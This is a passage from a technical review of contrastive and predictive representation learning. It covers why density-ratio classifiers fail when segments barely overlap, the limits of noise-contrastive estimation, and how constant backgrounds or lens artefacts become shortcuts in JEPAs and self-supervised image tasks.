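The two densities are equal about 0.000005 away from zero, so the classifier has to place its boundary there. But among 10,000 draws from the broad Gaussian, the one closest to zero is typically about 0.00009 away, or roughly 90 standard deviations of the peaked distribution. There are no data between the two sets of samples, so a wide range of curves through the gap fits them almost equally well.

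When Rhodes and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of samples, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. They found the same inefficiency with other common classification losses. These results also agree with earlier theory on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $p'$, which is the average of $\log(p(x)/p'(x))$ over draws from $p$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. According to that theory, lower bounds on the divergence obtained from density ratios are tight only if the number of samples is exponential in the number of nats.

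Rhodes and colleagues give a rough limit of 20 nats, based on their experiments rather than a theorem. Below it, estimation by classification typically works, and well above it, the estimate is often severely wrong. The method failed in their own Gaussian example even though the peaked Gaussian has a divergence of only 13.3 nats from the broad one, by the standard formula. In the three-segment example, neighbouring segments have a divergence of $(s^2+1)/2$ nats, which passes 20 at a separation $s$ of about 6.2.

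Many small differences can add up to a chasm. Rhodes and colleagues also compared pairs of variables with a correlation of 0.8 against uncorrelated ones. Each pair contributes about half a nat of divergence, so about 40 pairs reach the limit, and above it the single classifier's estimates became severely inaccurate. If 40 independent sources each shift their mean by one standard deviation between two segments, their divergences also add up to 20 nats, although no single source separates the segments well.

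Rhodes and colleagues tested whether a bad density ratio also means a bad representation, using pairs of grids of handwritten characters. In a true pair, each letter in one grid was followed in the alphabet by the letter in the same cell of the other. After contrastive training, they used a linear classifier to predict each letter's position in the alphabet from the representation. When the grids grew from four characters to nine, the methods based on a single density ratio lost between 20 and 60 per cent in accuracy, while a version that replaced the one easy comparison with a chain of harder ones lost about 3 per cent. This suggests that the training task caused the drop, since the letters were equally legible in both cases. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, though, because matching a few of the nine letters is enough to recognise most true pairs, and a network may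 also stop there for other reasons.

### Weights that grow without limit

Choi and colleagues analyze the case where two distributions overlap but the samples drawn from them do not. They take two Gaussians with variance one and means $m$ and $-m$. The true log density ratio is $2mx$, which logistic regression with the score $w_0+w_1x$ can represent exactly. With infinite data, the regression would find $w_0=0$ and $w_1=2m$.

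Suppose that every sample from the first Gaussian is positive and every sample from the second is negative. Any positive $w_1$, with $w_0=0$, then classifies them all correctly. Increasing $w_1$ always raises the predicted probability of the correct class for every sample, so the loss has no minimum at any finite $w_1$, and $w_1$ grows for as long as training continues. Only a sample on the wrong side of zero can stop this growth, because a large weight gives such a sample a large loss. The number of samples needed to see one grows exponentially with $m^2$. With $m=4$, the same separation as $s=8$ above, 1,000 samples from each Gaussian all fall on the correct sides about 94 per cent of the time.

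In practice, the weights stop growing for other reasons, such as a penalty on large values or the end of training. Hyvärinen and Morioka used such a penalty in their simulations to prevent overfitting. The penalty keeps the weights finite, but when the samples are separable, the size of the weights depends mostly on the penalty's strength and gives little information about the densities.

An error in the scale of a log ratio hardly matters for classification, since the boundary can still be in the right place. It can be serious for recovering sources, because the recovery subtracts one log ratio from another. In the three-segment example, suppose that the learned $r_2$ gives source 1 a coefficient that is 5 per cent too large. This adds $0.05z_1$ to the estimate of source 2 at $s=1$, and $0.4z_1$ at $s=8$. Because $z_1$ averages 16 in the last segment, the estimate there shifts by more than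 six standard deviations of source 2 when $s=8$.

In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) show a similar failure with two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1. A binary classifier separated them easily, but its estimate of the log ratio was completely wrong. The estimate became much better when they added a third class, drawn from a broad Cauchy distribution that overlaps both Gaussians, and trained one classifier on all three.

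TCL already trains one classifier on many classes. If the argument carries over, two very different segments need not cause trouble as long as other segments overlap with both. A recording that changes gradually should then be safer than one that jumps between two states, even if the first and last minutes differ equally in both recordings. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for TCL. In the three-segment example, the middle segment does not help at large $s$ because it is far from both neighbours.

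### The older warning from noise-contrastive estimation

The idea that a classification task can be too easy to teach a model much is older than TCL. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed fitting a statistical model by training a classifier to distinguish the observed data from artificial noise. The classifier's score is computed from the model's log density, so a good classifier implies a good density estimate. They showed that the estimate converges to the true density as the amount of data grows, even if the model's density doesn't integrate to one. This makes the method useful for models whose normalising constant is hard to compute.

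The user has to choose the noise, and the choice affects how much the classifier can learn. In *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, Ceylan and Gutmann (2018) argue that the noise samples "ought to resemble the observed data" so that the classification problem is not too easy. Their method generates the noise from the data to spare the user this choice. Noise distributed exactly like the data is not always best, but Chehab and colleagues find that the theoretically optimal noise may be hard to sample from and can be only modestly better.

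A common compromise is Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the data. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, prove that this can fail badly in high dimensions. Their proof turns on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their best values. Let $p_D$ be the density of the data and $p_N$ that of the noise, and let the model's log density be a weighted sum of known functions of $x$, collected in a list $T(x)$. At the true parameters, the Hessian is

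$$\nabla^2\mathcal L=\frac12\int\frac{p_D(x)\,p_N(x)}{p_D(x)+p_N(x)}\,T(x)T(x)^\top\,dx.$$

The fraction is never larger than the smaller of the two densities, so a region where either density is negligible contributes almost nothing, even if it contains many points from the other distribution. If the overlap vanishes, the loss becomes flat, and very different parameters give nearly the same value.

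Lee and colleagues showed how easily this happens using data with independent coordinates, each with a density proportional to $\exp(-x^4/\sigma^4)$ and scaled to have variance one. This density is smooth, has a single peak, and overlaps heavily with a Gaussian. But the small differences multiply across coordinates, so in $D$ dimensions the data and noise share at most $0.991^D$ of their probability mass, which is about 0.4 for 100 dimensions and 0.0001 for 1,000. When the number of samples $n$ is large, the expected squared error of the parameters is approximately $C/n$, where $C$ is exponential in $D$.

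This creates both an optimisation problem and a statistical one. Ordinary gradient descent works poorly on a flat loss, but rescaling the gradients or using second derivatives can help. The statistical error remains even if the optimiser finds the exact minimum, because that minimum is in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues therefore call the statistical problem a fundamental limitation of the loss.

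Their theorem concerns the parameters of a density model and one specially constructed data distribution, so it does not give a sample size for TCL. But it shows that matching two summary statistics does not prevent the problem when there are many dimensions. The dependence on overlap is the same as in the three-segment table.

### When the classifier is already confident

A lack of samples and a lack of gradient often occur together, but the second would remain with unlimited data. For one data point, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of segment $k$ is

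$$p(k\mid x)-1\ \text{ if } k \text{ is the correct segment},\qquad p(k\mid x)\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

If the classifier gives the correct segment a probability of 0.9999, none of these derivatives exceeds 0.0001 in size. They scale the data point's contribution to every encoder update, so the network learns almost nothing more from that data point, even about sources it has not yet represented.

In the three-segment example, the effect can be calculated exactly for two neighbouring segments. Suppose the classifier already uses source 1 in the best possible way and gives source 2 a weight of zero. With unlimited data, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 0.20 at a separation of $s=1$, 0.017 at $s=4$ and 0.000025 at $s=8$ (also the author's own calculation). Gradient descent with a fixed step size would therefore start using source 2 about 8,000 times more slowly at $s=8$ than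 at $s=1$. Nearly all of the weak signal at $s=8$ comes from rare points. About one point in 32,000 falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and a typical training batch contains none.

In principle, longer training can fix this. So can an optimiser that enlarges small gradients, although it also enlarges their random fluctuations. If the network learned both sources at the same speed from the start, the encoder could learn source 2 before the gradients faded. The risk is greatest when the easy source is also quick to learn. This fits the observation by Geirhos and colleagues that learning under cross-entropy tends to stop after the network finds a simple predictor.

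### Too few outputs for the sources

Unlimited data and a perfect optimiser cannot make up for an encoder with too few outputs. The TCL guarantee requires an output for every source that changes, so it applies to Hyvärinen and Morioka's ten-output encoder for brain recordings only if no more than ten sources change.

If more sources change than the encoder can represent, it learns to keep the ones that minimize the loss. With one output and a large $s$ in the three-segment example, it will represent source 1 almost exclusively. The classifier computes each segment's score as a constant plus a multiple of that output, but the log ratios $r_2$ and $r_3$ cannot both be linear functions of one number, so some information is lost. At $s=8$, dropping source 2 raises the loss by only about $10^{-5}$ nats, while dropping source 1 would leave the two outer segments indistinguishable.

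The selection therefore favours whatever separates the segments best, which may not be what the designer wanted. A source with a small but scientifically interesting change can be left out in favour of a large drift. Unlike the other faults, this one is easy to test for by adding outputs and seeing whether a probe finds more sources. But even when a network has enough outputs for every source, several may repeat the same easy source if the gradient for the rest has faded.

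### Segments that do not overlap at all

The last fault lies in the data's distribution. Noise-contrastive estimation requires the support of the noise, meaning the set of values it can produce, to contain the support of the data. Lee and colleagues restate this condition from Gutmann and Hyvärinen's work. For classifiers with several classes, Srivastava and colleagues derive the log density ratios only for values of $x$ that at least one class can produce.

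Suppose a source is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first segment and between 2 and 3 in the second. Wherever one density is positive, the other is zero, so the log density ratio is plus or minus infinity. The right-hand side of the equation that links the classifier's scores to $\log p_k(x)-\log p_1(x)$ is then never finite, so the equations in the proof can't be stacked and solved. The loss can still get arbitrarily close to zero with an encoder that encodes only whether this source is above 1.5, with no finer detail about it and no information about the other sources.

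If one component has disjoint supports across segments, so do the whole observations. A second source would then be missed even if its own supports overlapped from segment to segment. A clock value, a file offset or a fixed label stamped into each segment would have this effect.

Hyvärinen and Morioka's source model implicitly rules out segments with no possible values in common. Only the multiplier $\lambda_{ik}$ changes between segments, while the functions it multiplies stay the same, so a value that is possible in one segment is possible in all of them. Two Gaussians with means a hundred standard deviations apart still overlap in this sense, although no recording will ever contain a point that shows it. The theorem therefore needs no upper limit on how much the segments differ.

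With a finite sample, nobody can tell disjoint supports from supports that overlap across a very wide gap, because in both cases the samples are perfectly separable and the weights grow. More data would help only if the supports overlap, and even then it would take an enormous amount to get points in the overlap. If the supports are disjoint, one has to change the segments or remove the source that separates them.

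### Does stronger auxiliary information always reduce the data needed?

The identifiability theorems do not specify how many samples a project needs. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, point out that all the earlier analyses assumed unlimited samples and ideal function learners. Their finite-sample analysis of the generalised contrastive method of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner combines properties of the contrastive loss, statistical bounds on generalisation, and numerical differentiation. It needs numerical differentiation because the identifiability argument uses derivatives, and a function that is accurate at the sampled points can still have inaccurate slopes.

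A recent preprint claims a much sharper result, and it seems to contradict the account given so far. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, states that the number of samples needed is proportional to

$$\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\Delta},$$

both as an upper and as a lower bound. Here $D$ is the number of sources, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $\epsilon$ is one minus the average correlation between true and recovered sources. $\Delta$ measures the "diversity" of the auxiliary variable. It is the smallest KL divergence between the source distributions for any two values of that variable, such as any two segments. On this account, doubling the divergence between segments halves the data requirement, however far apart they already are.

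The main difficulty is the definition of $\Delta$, which measures the divergence of all the sources together, so a single source can account for all of it. Suppose the means in the three-segment example were $(0,0)$, $(s,0)$ and $(2s,0)$, so that source 2 never moved. Then $\Delta=s^2/2$, which grows without bound as $s$ increases, and the formula requires fewer and fewer samples. But source 2's column in $L$ is zero, so no amount of data can recover that source. A positive $\Delta$ is therefore not enough for identifiability, although Jiang presents it as the key identifiability condition. The conditions in the original theorems, full column rank or the assumption of variability, concern each source separately, and $\Delta$ does not include them.

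The formula also fails to describe the original example, in which both sources are recoverable. As $s$ increases from 1 to 8, $\Delta$ rises from 1 to 32.5, so the predicted data requirement falls by a factor of about 32. Over the same range, the number of errors source 2 prevents falls by a factor of more than 17,000.

The proof has gaps at the corresponding places:

- It asserts that the curvature of the loss at the optimum is at least $\Delta$ in every direction, with no derivation beyond a remark about Fisher information. Lee and colleagues prove nearly the reverse for noise-contrastive estimation, where the curvature is bounded above by a quantity that vanishes with the overlap. The two losses differ, so this does not formally refute the claim, but the slopes and losses in the three-segment example behave as Lee's bound would suggest.
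- It treats the bounds on the loss and on its slope as constants. For Gaussian segments, the slope of the log ratio equals the distance between the means, so these "constants" grow with the separation. Holding them fixed excludes the case in which segments become very far apart.
- It claims that the excess loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ that Jiang attributes to Lyu and Fu. But the inequality from which this follows contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{D/n}$, which disappears in the final step. With that term kept, the argument gives only the slower rate.

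Jiang's experiments don't resolve this either, because they stop short of the range in which the density chasm would appear. They tested the effect of diversity at four values of $\Delta$, from 0.5 to 5. The number of samples required fell from 25,000 to 2,500 as $\Delta$ increased, close to the predicted pattern. But in the three-segment example, $\Delta=5$ corresponds to a separation of only 3, where the segments still overlap considerably.

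The experiments did not show the predicted effect of sample size. The error should fall with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 500 to 10,000 should divide it by about 4.5. In the early training runs, the error rose with more data. Across 15 configurations, the best showed a decrease of less than half a per cent over that range. Jiang attributes this to running gradient descent for a limited time rather than finding the exact minimum of the loss. As evidence, Jiang notes that the error fell with more data when training started near the true solution, from 0.58 to 0.51, though this is still far short of a factor of 4.5.

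The preprint also reports conflicting results for ten sources, $\Delta=1$ and 5,000 samples. In one experiment, this many samples is enough for an error of 0.10. In another, the error is between 0.53 and 0.65 and gets worse with longer training. The preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy, and it has a placeholder instead of a link to the code. It is weak evidence about how much data TCL or related methods need.

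The claim is partly right, because a larger change in a source makes that source easier to recover from limited data. In the three-segment example, moving source 2 by two standard deviations instead of one would make it much more useful to the classifier. But a larger change in source 1 makes source 2 harder to learn. A single measure of divergence between segments cannot distinguish these effects, since it increases in both cases.

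## Which slow or constant signals take over in time-series learning?

In the three-segment example, one source separated the segments so well that training did little to make the network represent the other. Real recordings often contain sources like that. The position of a sensor, the background of a scene, the lighting and a speaker's voice hardly change during a recording but differ from one recording to the next. Because they change so little, they are also easy to predict. A network can therefore use them to tell recordings apart, or to pick out the true continuation of a recording, without representing anything that changes during the recording.

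### Why one classifier per session removes the shortcut

When session artefacts took over the single classifier in the MEG experiment, Hyvärinen and Morioka gave each session its own classifier. To see why this helps, split the loss in two. The lowest cross-entropy a classifier can reach is the entropy $H$, the uncertainty about the segment that remains once $x$ is known. For a single classifier,

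$$H(\text{session, segment}\mid x)=H(\text{session}\mid x)+H(\text{segment}\mid \text{session},x).$$

An encoder can use a sensor offset that stays constant throughout each session to tell sessions apart, which can reduce the first term of the loss to zero. The offset doesn't distinguish segments within a session, so the second term is unchanged. With 18 sessions of 48 segments, an encoder that represents only the offset therefore achieves 43 per cent of the largest possible reduction in the loss.

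When each session has its own classifier, the designer's choice of classifier already reveals the session, so only the second term remains. The offset then adds a fixed amount to each segment's score, which the classifier's constant $b_k$ could add anyway.

This change removes the reward for representing the offset but does not penalise it, so the encoder may still represent it, for example to correct for a helmet that sat differently on each head. The change also removes the reward for representing real differences between whole sessions, such as a volunteer who was sleepy throughout one session. Hyvärinen and Morioka inspected the sensor patterns behind the hidden units and found none that seemed to represent an artefact. They give no figures for the single classifier, so the size of the original problem is unknown.

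### Drift within a session

Separate classifiers do not help with a signal that drifts during a session. Electrodes dry out and volunteers tire, so a reading's baseline can indicate its approximate time. TCL uses that time as the label, so the network can use the drift to solve the task.

Drift has misled researchers using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. Several papers claimed to identify from EEG what kind of object a person was looking at. *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) traced these results to the order of the pictures. In the original experiment, volunteers saw all the pictures of one kind in a single run, called a block, and the test trials came from the same runs as the training trials. EEG readings taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person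 sees, which was enough for the classifiers to identify the block and therefore the kind of picture. When Li and colleagues mixed the kinds of picture at random, the classifiers failed.

In a block design, the category label works as a segment number, so these classifiers were effectively solving TCL's auxiliary task. An experimenter who shows pictures can shuffle them, but a resting recording has no stimuli to shuffle, so good segment classification could reflect changing brain activity, equipment drift or both.

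### Negatives with the same voice

In speech, the speaker's voice is the equivalent of the session artefact. Van den Oord and colleagues' phone accuracy rose from 57.3 per cent with mixed-speaker negatives to 64.6 per cent with negatives from the same speaker. Accuracy also reached 64.6 per cent when the mixed-speaker negatives included other moments from the current recording, and 65.2 per cent when all the negatives came from that recording.

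It seems to be enough for some of the negatives to share the speaker's voice. The encoder can use the voice to rule out other speakers, but it still has to find the true match among the remaining candidates. The three higher accuracies are too close to rank the methods.

### A fixed background and a moving dot

The same problem appears in video. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a predictor forecasts an encoder's representation of the next observation. The model doesn't have to reconstruct pixels, so in principle the encoder can ignore irrelevant detail. But it can also ignore relevant detail, because it determines the predictor's targets.

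Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this on short videos of a dot moving in a square. Each video had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the predictor received the dot's movement at each step as input. They added background noise, either random pixels or CIFAR-10 photographs. The noise either changed in every frame or stayed fixed within a video but differed between videos. After training the model on a million videos, they used a linear probe to read the dot's position from the predicted representations.

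Sobal and colleagues trained one JEPA with InfoNCE and another with VICReg, a loss that uses no negative examples. Both performed well with changing noise but failed with fixed noise, even though the researchers tried 100 settings for each noise type and level. A model that reconstructed the pixels performed well with both kinds of noise until the noise became very bright.

They also show that the loss can reach its minimum without the dot. Suppose that the background pixels are independent Gaussian values, fixed within each film, and that the encoder copies some of them. The predictor can then return its input unchanged. VICReg's loss has three parts, and this solution satisfies all of them:

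- The prediction error is zero, because the copied values are the same in the next frame.
- The variance penalty, which applies when an output varies too little across a batch of films, is zero if the noise is strong enough.
- The covariance penalty, which applies when outputs are correlated across the batch, is zero apart from chance correlations, because the pixels are independent.

For InfoNCE, Sobal and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, the loss is lowest when matching pairs have identical representations and the representations as a whole spread evenly over a sphere. Representations that copy the noise can meet both conditions.

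The argument proves that an encoder doesn't need to represent the dot to minimize the loss, but not that training will leave the dot out. Since the predictor is given the movements, the dot's position is also perfectly predictable, and an encoder could represent it without raising the loss. The background is probably easier to learn because it has 784 pixels to copy and the predictor can ignore the movements.

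A second dataset had no noise and contained three dots, each in its own colour channel. One dot moved according to the known actions, one moved unpredictably and one stayed still. The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error in a square with sides of length one.

| Training method | Dot with known actions | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
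| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Predicting the action from two frames | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstructing the pixels | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised training on positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs captured only the stationary dot, which is fair for VICReg but seems too strong for InfoNCE. VICReg's average error on the controllable dot was higher than an untrained network's. The probe is applied to a forecast made from the first frame, so even the supervised network cannot track the unpredictable dot, and its error of 0.180 on that dot probably reflects information about where the dot started. The InfoNCE model's error was close to this and was the same on the controllable dot, which suggests that it represented where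 both dots started but did not learn how actions moved them.

Sobal and colleagues note that they tested only toy data and two losses. They speculate that a JEPA trained on dashcam videos might represent cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of other drivers.

### Noise that lasts about as long as the recording

Real nuisance signals are rarely either constant or completely new in every frame. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, studied the cases in between. They added noise with a chosen strength $\sigma$ and correlation time $\tau$ to every pixel:

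$$x_t=c_t+\sigma(\mu+u_t),\qquad u_t=\alpha u_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,e_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the clean frame, $\mu$ is the average noise level, and $u_t$ is the deviation from that level. The term $e_t$ is a new random deviation with mean zero, drawn at each frame, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the previous frame's deviation remains. The noise's correlation between frames falls by a factor of $e$ every $\tau=-1/\ln\alpha$ frames. At $\alpha=0$ the noise is new in every frame, and at $\alpha=1$ it stays fixed for the whole trajectory (one recording of $T$ frames).

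The experiments used InfoNCE to train two quite different systems. One was the InfoNCE model of Sobal and colleagues, trained on the moving dot. The other, DySIB, learns a compressed representation that preserves the information in a recording's past that helps predict its future. It was trained on 1,000 real 60-frame videos of a swinging pendulum and probed for the pendulum's angle.

In both systems, the negatives for frame $t$ normally come from the same moment in other trajectories. With these across-trajectory negatives and changing noise, the probe error stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the true positions or angles. With fixed noise, the error rose with $\sigma$ towards the level of random guessing. For the dot, Gulati and Nemenman also varied $\tau$ and found that the error rose steadily, with the transition at about $\tau=T$ whatever the length of the trajectory.

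A version of DySIB with only two outputs made the failure visible. Without noise, or with changing noise, its representations of the pendulum videos formed a ring, and position on the ring followed the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise, the ring broke into clusters, one for each trajectory. Each trajectory still traced an arc that followed the local motion, but the arcs did not line up, so the same angle had different representations in different videos.

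Gulati and Nemenman then took the negatives from other moments of the same trajectory. Fixed noise is identical in all of these candidates, so it cannot help identify the true match. With these negatives, the ring reappeared, and the probe error under fixed noise followed the supervised baseline in both systems.

With within-trajectory negatives, the error was low for very short and very long $\tau$ but peaked near $\tau=T$. The peak was small for weak noise and grew with $\sigma$. It arises because the model can carry the noise forward in its prediction and use it to distinguish the next frame from more distant ones. For $T=17$ and $\tau=17$, the noise correlation is 0.94 between neighbouring frames but only 0.39 between the first and last frames. With $\tau=170$, the two correlations are 0.99 and 0.91, so the noise is much less useful for telling frames apart.

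Longer trajectories lowered the peak error, and its excess over the supervised error fell approximately as a power of the trajectory length $T$. When negatives were drawn across trajectories, longer trajectories did not help, because the fixed pattern makes a long trajectory as easy to identify as a short one.

The absolute errors are probably lower than they would be in practice. For each noise condition in the dot experiment, Gulati and Nemenman trained 50 models with different settings and reported the one with the lowest probe error. Choosing that model required the true positions, which nobody has for a new kind of recording. The comparison between the two kinds of negatives is more reliable, because the models for both were chosen this way and the five best settings showed a similar pattern.

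Within-trajectory negatives also require each trajectory to visit a wide range of states. If a pendulum hardly moves, its frames differ little, even in a long video. If it completes more than one period, the loss pushes apart frames that show the same physical state. Gulati and Nemenman warn of both problems. They also warn about systems with chaotic or high-dimensional states, which they did not test, and they have no theory for the power law.

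### Conditioning on time or on trajectory

Gulati and Nemenman explain the difference between the two kinds of negatives through mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. InfoNCE maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the predicted representation $\hat Z_t$ and the actual representation $Z_t$. The choice of negatives determines what this information is conditional on:

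$$\text{across trajectories: } I(Z_t;\hat Z_t\mid t),\qquad \text{within a trajectory: } I(Z_t;\hat Z_t\mid \text{trajectory}).$$

When the candidates come from different trajectories at the same moment, anything that differs between trajectories can help the encoder find the match, and a fixed background is enough on its own. Candidates from the same trajectory share that background, so the encoder has to use something that changes over time. Using a separate classifier for each MEG session works the same way, because signals determined by the session alone no longer help.

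This reading also implies a risk for within-trajectory negatives. If a camera stamps the frame number on each picture, a predictor can identify the true match within a trajectory just by adding one to the last number. The stamp doesn't help with negatives from other trajectories, because every candidate then has the same number. A steady drift, like the one in the EEG experiments, could give similar but less precise information. Gulati and Nemenman suggest mixing both kinds of negatives on a schedule, but leave this for future work.

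The method also removes the reward for constants that the designer wants, such as the length of a pendulum.

### Predictive methods without negatives

Many recent JEPAs use no negatives and instead avoid collapse with a regulariser, an extra loss term that makes the representations spread out. LeWorldModel, for example, uses SIGReg, which pushes the representations in a batch towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Differences between recordings can produce all of this spread, so encoding each recording's fixed background remains a shortcut.

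Sobal and colleagues suggested three remedies: using differences between images as input, adding a constraint against representations that stay constant over time, and building a hierarchy of predictors. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the first two on simple synthetic games. In Pong, a ball moves quickly while the scoreboard changes slowly. In Dino, a dinosaur jumps over a cactus under a static sky. The table gives the error of a powerful nonlinear probe, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. For the three SIGReg variants marked as tuned, Karmann and colleagues searched for the best settings in each game.

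| Training method | Pong: ball | Pong: scoreboard | Dino: cactus | Dino: sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.115 | 0.833 | 0.004 |
| SIGReg across the batch, default settings | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.769 | 0.005 |
| SIGReg across the batch, tuned | 0.163 | 0.012 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| SIGReg across time, tuned | 0.022 | 1.002 | 0.005 | 1.004 |
| SIGReg across both, tuned | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.650 | 0.016 |
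| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Applying SIGReg across the batch made the encoder represent slow features and lose fast ones. Applying it across time had the opposite effect. This closely matches the conditioning argument, although SIGReg uses no negatives. Requiring variation across both the batch and time was a better compromise, but the encoder still lost most information about the cactus.

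MotionJEPA adds a second encoder, which receives the difference between two consecutive frames. A third network predicts this encoder's output from the main encoder's representations of the two frames. Subtracting the frames removes everything that stayed the same, so the main encoder can help with the prediction only by representing what moved. MotionJEPA applies SIGReg to both encoders, which prevents the second from giving a constant output. Sobal and colleagues had warned that difference images discard useful background. MotionJEPA avoids this because its main encoder still sees the full frame.

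In Dino, the default SIGReg model learned the dinosaur's position and then lost it. The probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000, with no sign of the problem in the training loss. In Pong, the untrained encoder carried more information about the ball than the default model did after training. A shortage of outputs cannot be the cause, since the encoder had 192 and each game needed only six to eight numbers to describe its state, apart from velocities.

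Karmann and colleagues also tested planning in four simulated control tasks. They replaced the plain background with a wood texture that varied between runs but stayed fixed within each one. Over 25 steps, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4 per cent of runs on average and MotionJEPA in 81.8 per cent. A model trained to predict the action from the change in representation reached 77.2 per cent, and combining action prediction with MotionJEPA gave the best result, 86.4 per cent. Action prediction needs recorded actions, however. In Pong, a related method represented the bats that the player controls but did not represent the ball or the scoreboard, much as Sobal and colleagues had found with their stationary dot.

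The evidence for MotionJEPA covers methods without negatives better than Gulati and Nemenman's does, but Karmann and colleagues designed the games and added the backgrounds to expose slow-feature bias. The texture was also still. A swaying tree or a moving shadow would remain after the subtraction, so the second encoder could represent it instead of the intended motion.

Two other recent papers change the representation. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) describes encoding only slow background features as a degenerate solution of the JEPA objective. It trains for planning with representations meant to ignore visual details irrelevant to future states, and reports that this does not require a reward signal. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) addresses the loss of velocity in models that predict the representation of a single frame. It separates pose from motion and computes motion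 from a difference, so repeated identical frames give a decoded velocity of exactly zero.

### When a slow feature does not win

It is tempting to conclude that a JEPA ranks features by speed and keeps the slowest. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that this is wrong, because features can help to predict one another. They assume an ideally trained encoder and a regulariser that fixes the entropy of the representation. Under these conditions, they prove that the encoder selects the set of features $S$ that maximises

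$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ contains the values of all the features in the set at time $t$.

This formula also explains why no set of features can score higher than a constant set with the same entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of $Y_{t+1}(S)$, and constant features reach this limit because their present values determine their next ones. A moving object whose next position follows exactly from its present one also reaches the limit. Noise that changes in every frame scores zero. These scores agree with the results of Sobal and colleagues for fixed and changing backgrounds.

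The formula differs from a simple ranking when one feature predicts another. Suppose a traffic light changes at random and a cyclist obeys it one step later. Nothing predicts the light, so a ranking by predictability would drop it. But the light predicts the cyclist, so keeping both can score higher than keeping the cyclist and an unrelated feature.

Levy and colleagues tested this with an artificial "light" and two images. At each step, one image was replaced, and with probability $q$ the light determined which one. The light's next value was always random, but as $q$ increased, a probe could read the light from the representation more accurately. In another test, the representation had limited space for two pairs of images. Making one pair more predictable improved its representation and weakened that of the other pair, whose behaviour had not changed. Adding a very predictable sensor to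 a recording could therefore displace features that the encoder previously represented.

These experiments used only three outputs to make the features compete, so they do not explain why Karmann and colleagues saw features disappear from an encoder with 192 outputs. The theory describes an ideal solution, but the dinosaur disappeared during training, and its disappearance may depend on the optimiser.

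Sobal and colleagues also suggested a hierarchy, which makes use of the preference for slow features. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacked several JEPAs, each with its own representation and each predicting further ahead than the one below. In a maze with a simulated four-legged ant, lower levels kept both the ant's position and its leg pose, while higher levels kept the position but lost much of the pose. Planning success rose from 18 per cent with one level to 73 per cent with three. The levels separated fast and slow features only when their speeds differed enough. In datasets where the fastest component varied less than twice as quickly as the slowest, the second level discarded little.

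A hierarchy does not by itself solve the fixed-background problem, because the bottom level is still an ordinary JEPA. The simulated planning tests used one camera and one background throughout, so the background could not distinguish one recording from another. For real robot videos, where the scene, lighting and objects changed between episodes, Zhang and colleagues added a term that predicts the robot's actions.

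## Which trivial cues have solved tasks on images, video and text?

On images, video and text, many shortcuts came from lenses, film editing or the code that researchers wrote to build their training examples. Unlike a speaker's voice or a fixed background, these cues were not part of the recorded scene. The best-known cases date from 2015 to 2019, and most of the tasks are no longer used to train large encoders. The cases are still useful evidence because researchers often measured results with and without the cue.

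### Patch position and the camera lens

For their patch-position task, Doersch and colleagues cut pairs of patches from 1.3 million photographs, with the second patch in one of eight positions around the first. They wanted the network to learn about objects and their parts, because placing an ear relative to an eye is much easier after recognising that both belong to a cat.

Both patches were deliberately taken from the same photograph, so they share colour and lighting, just as negatives from the same speaker share a voice. If the task had been to spot a patch swapped in from another photograph, differences in colour and lighting would have been enough to solve it.

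The remaining cues were textures and lines that continue from one patch to the next. To hide them, Doersch and colleagues left 48-pixel gaps between patches 96 pixels wide. They also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels to make long straight lines less useful.

The network still used another shortcut, chromatic aberration, which occurs because camera lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, this makes the green part of the image slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, so edges have thin coloured fringes that get wider towards the borders of the picture. The network can use these fringes to locate each patch relative to the lens, and so determine the patches' relative position without recognising the object they show.

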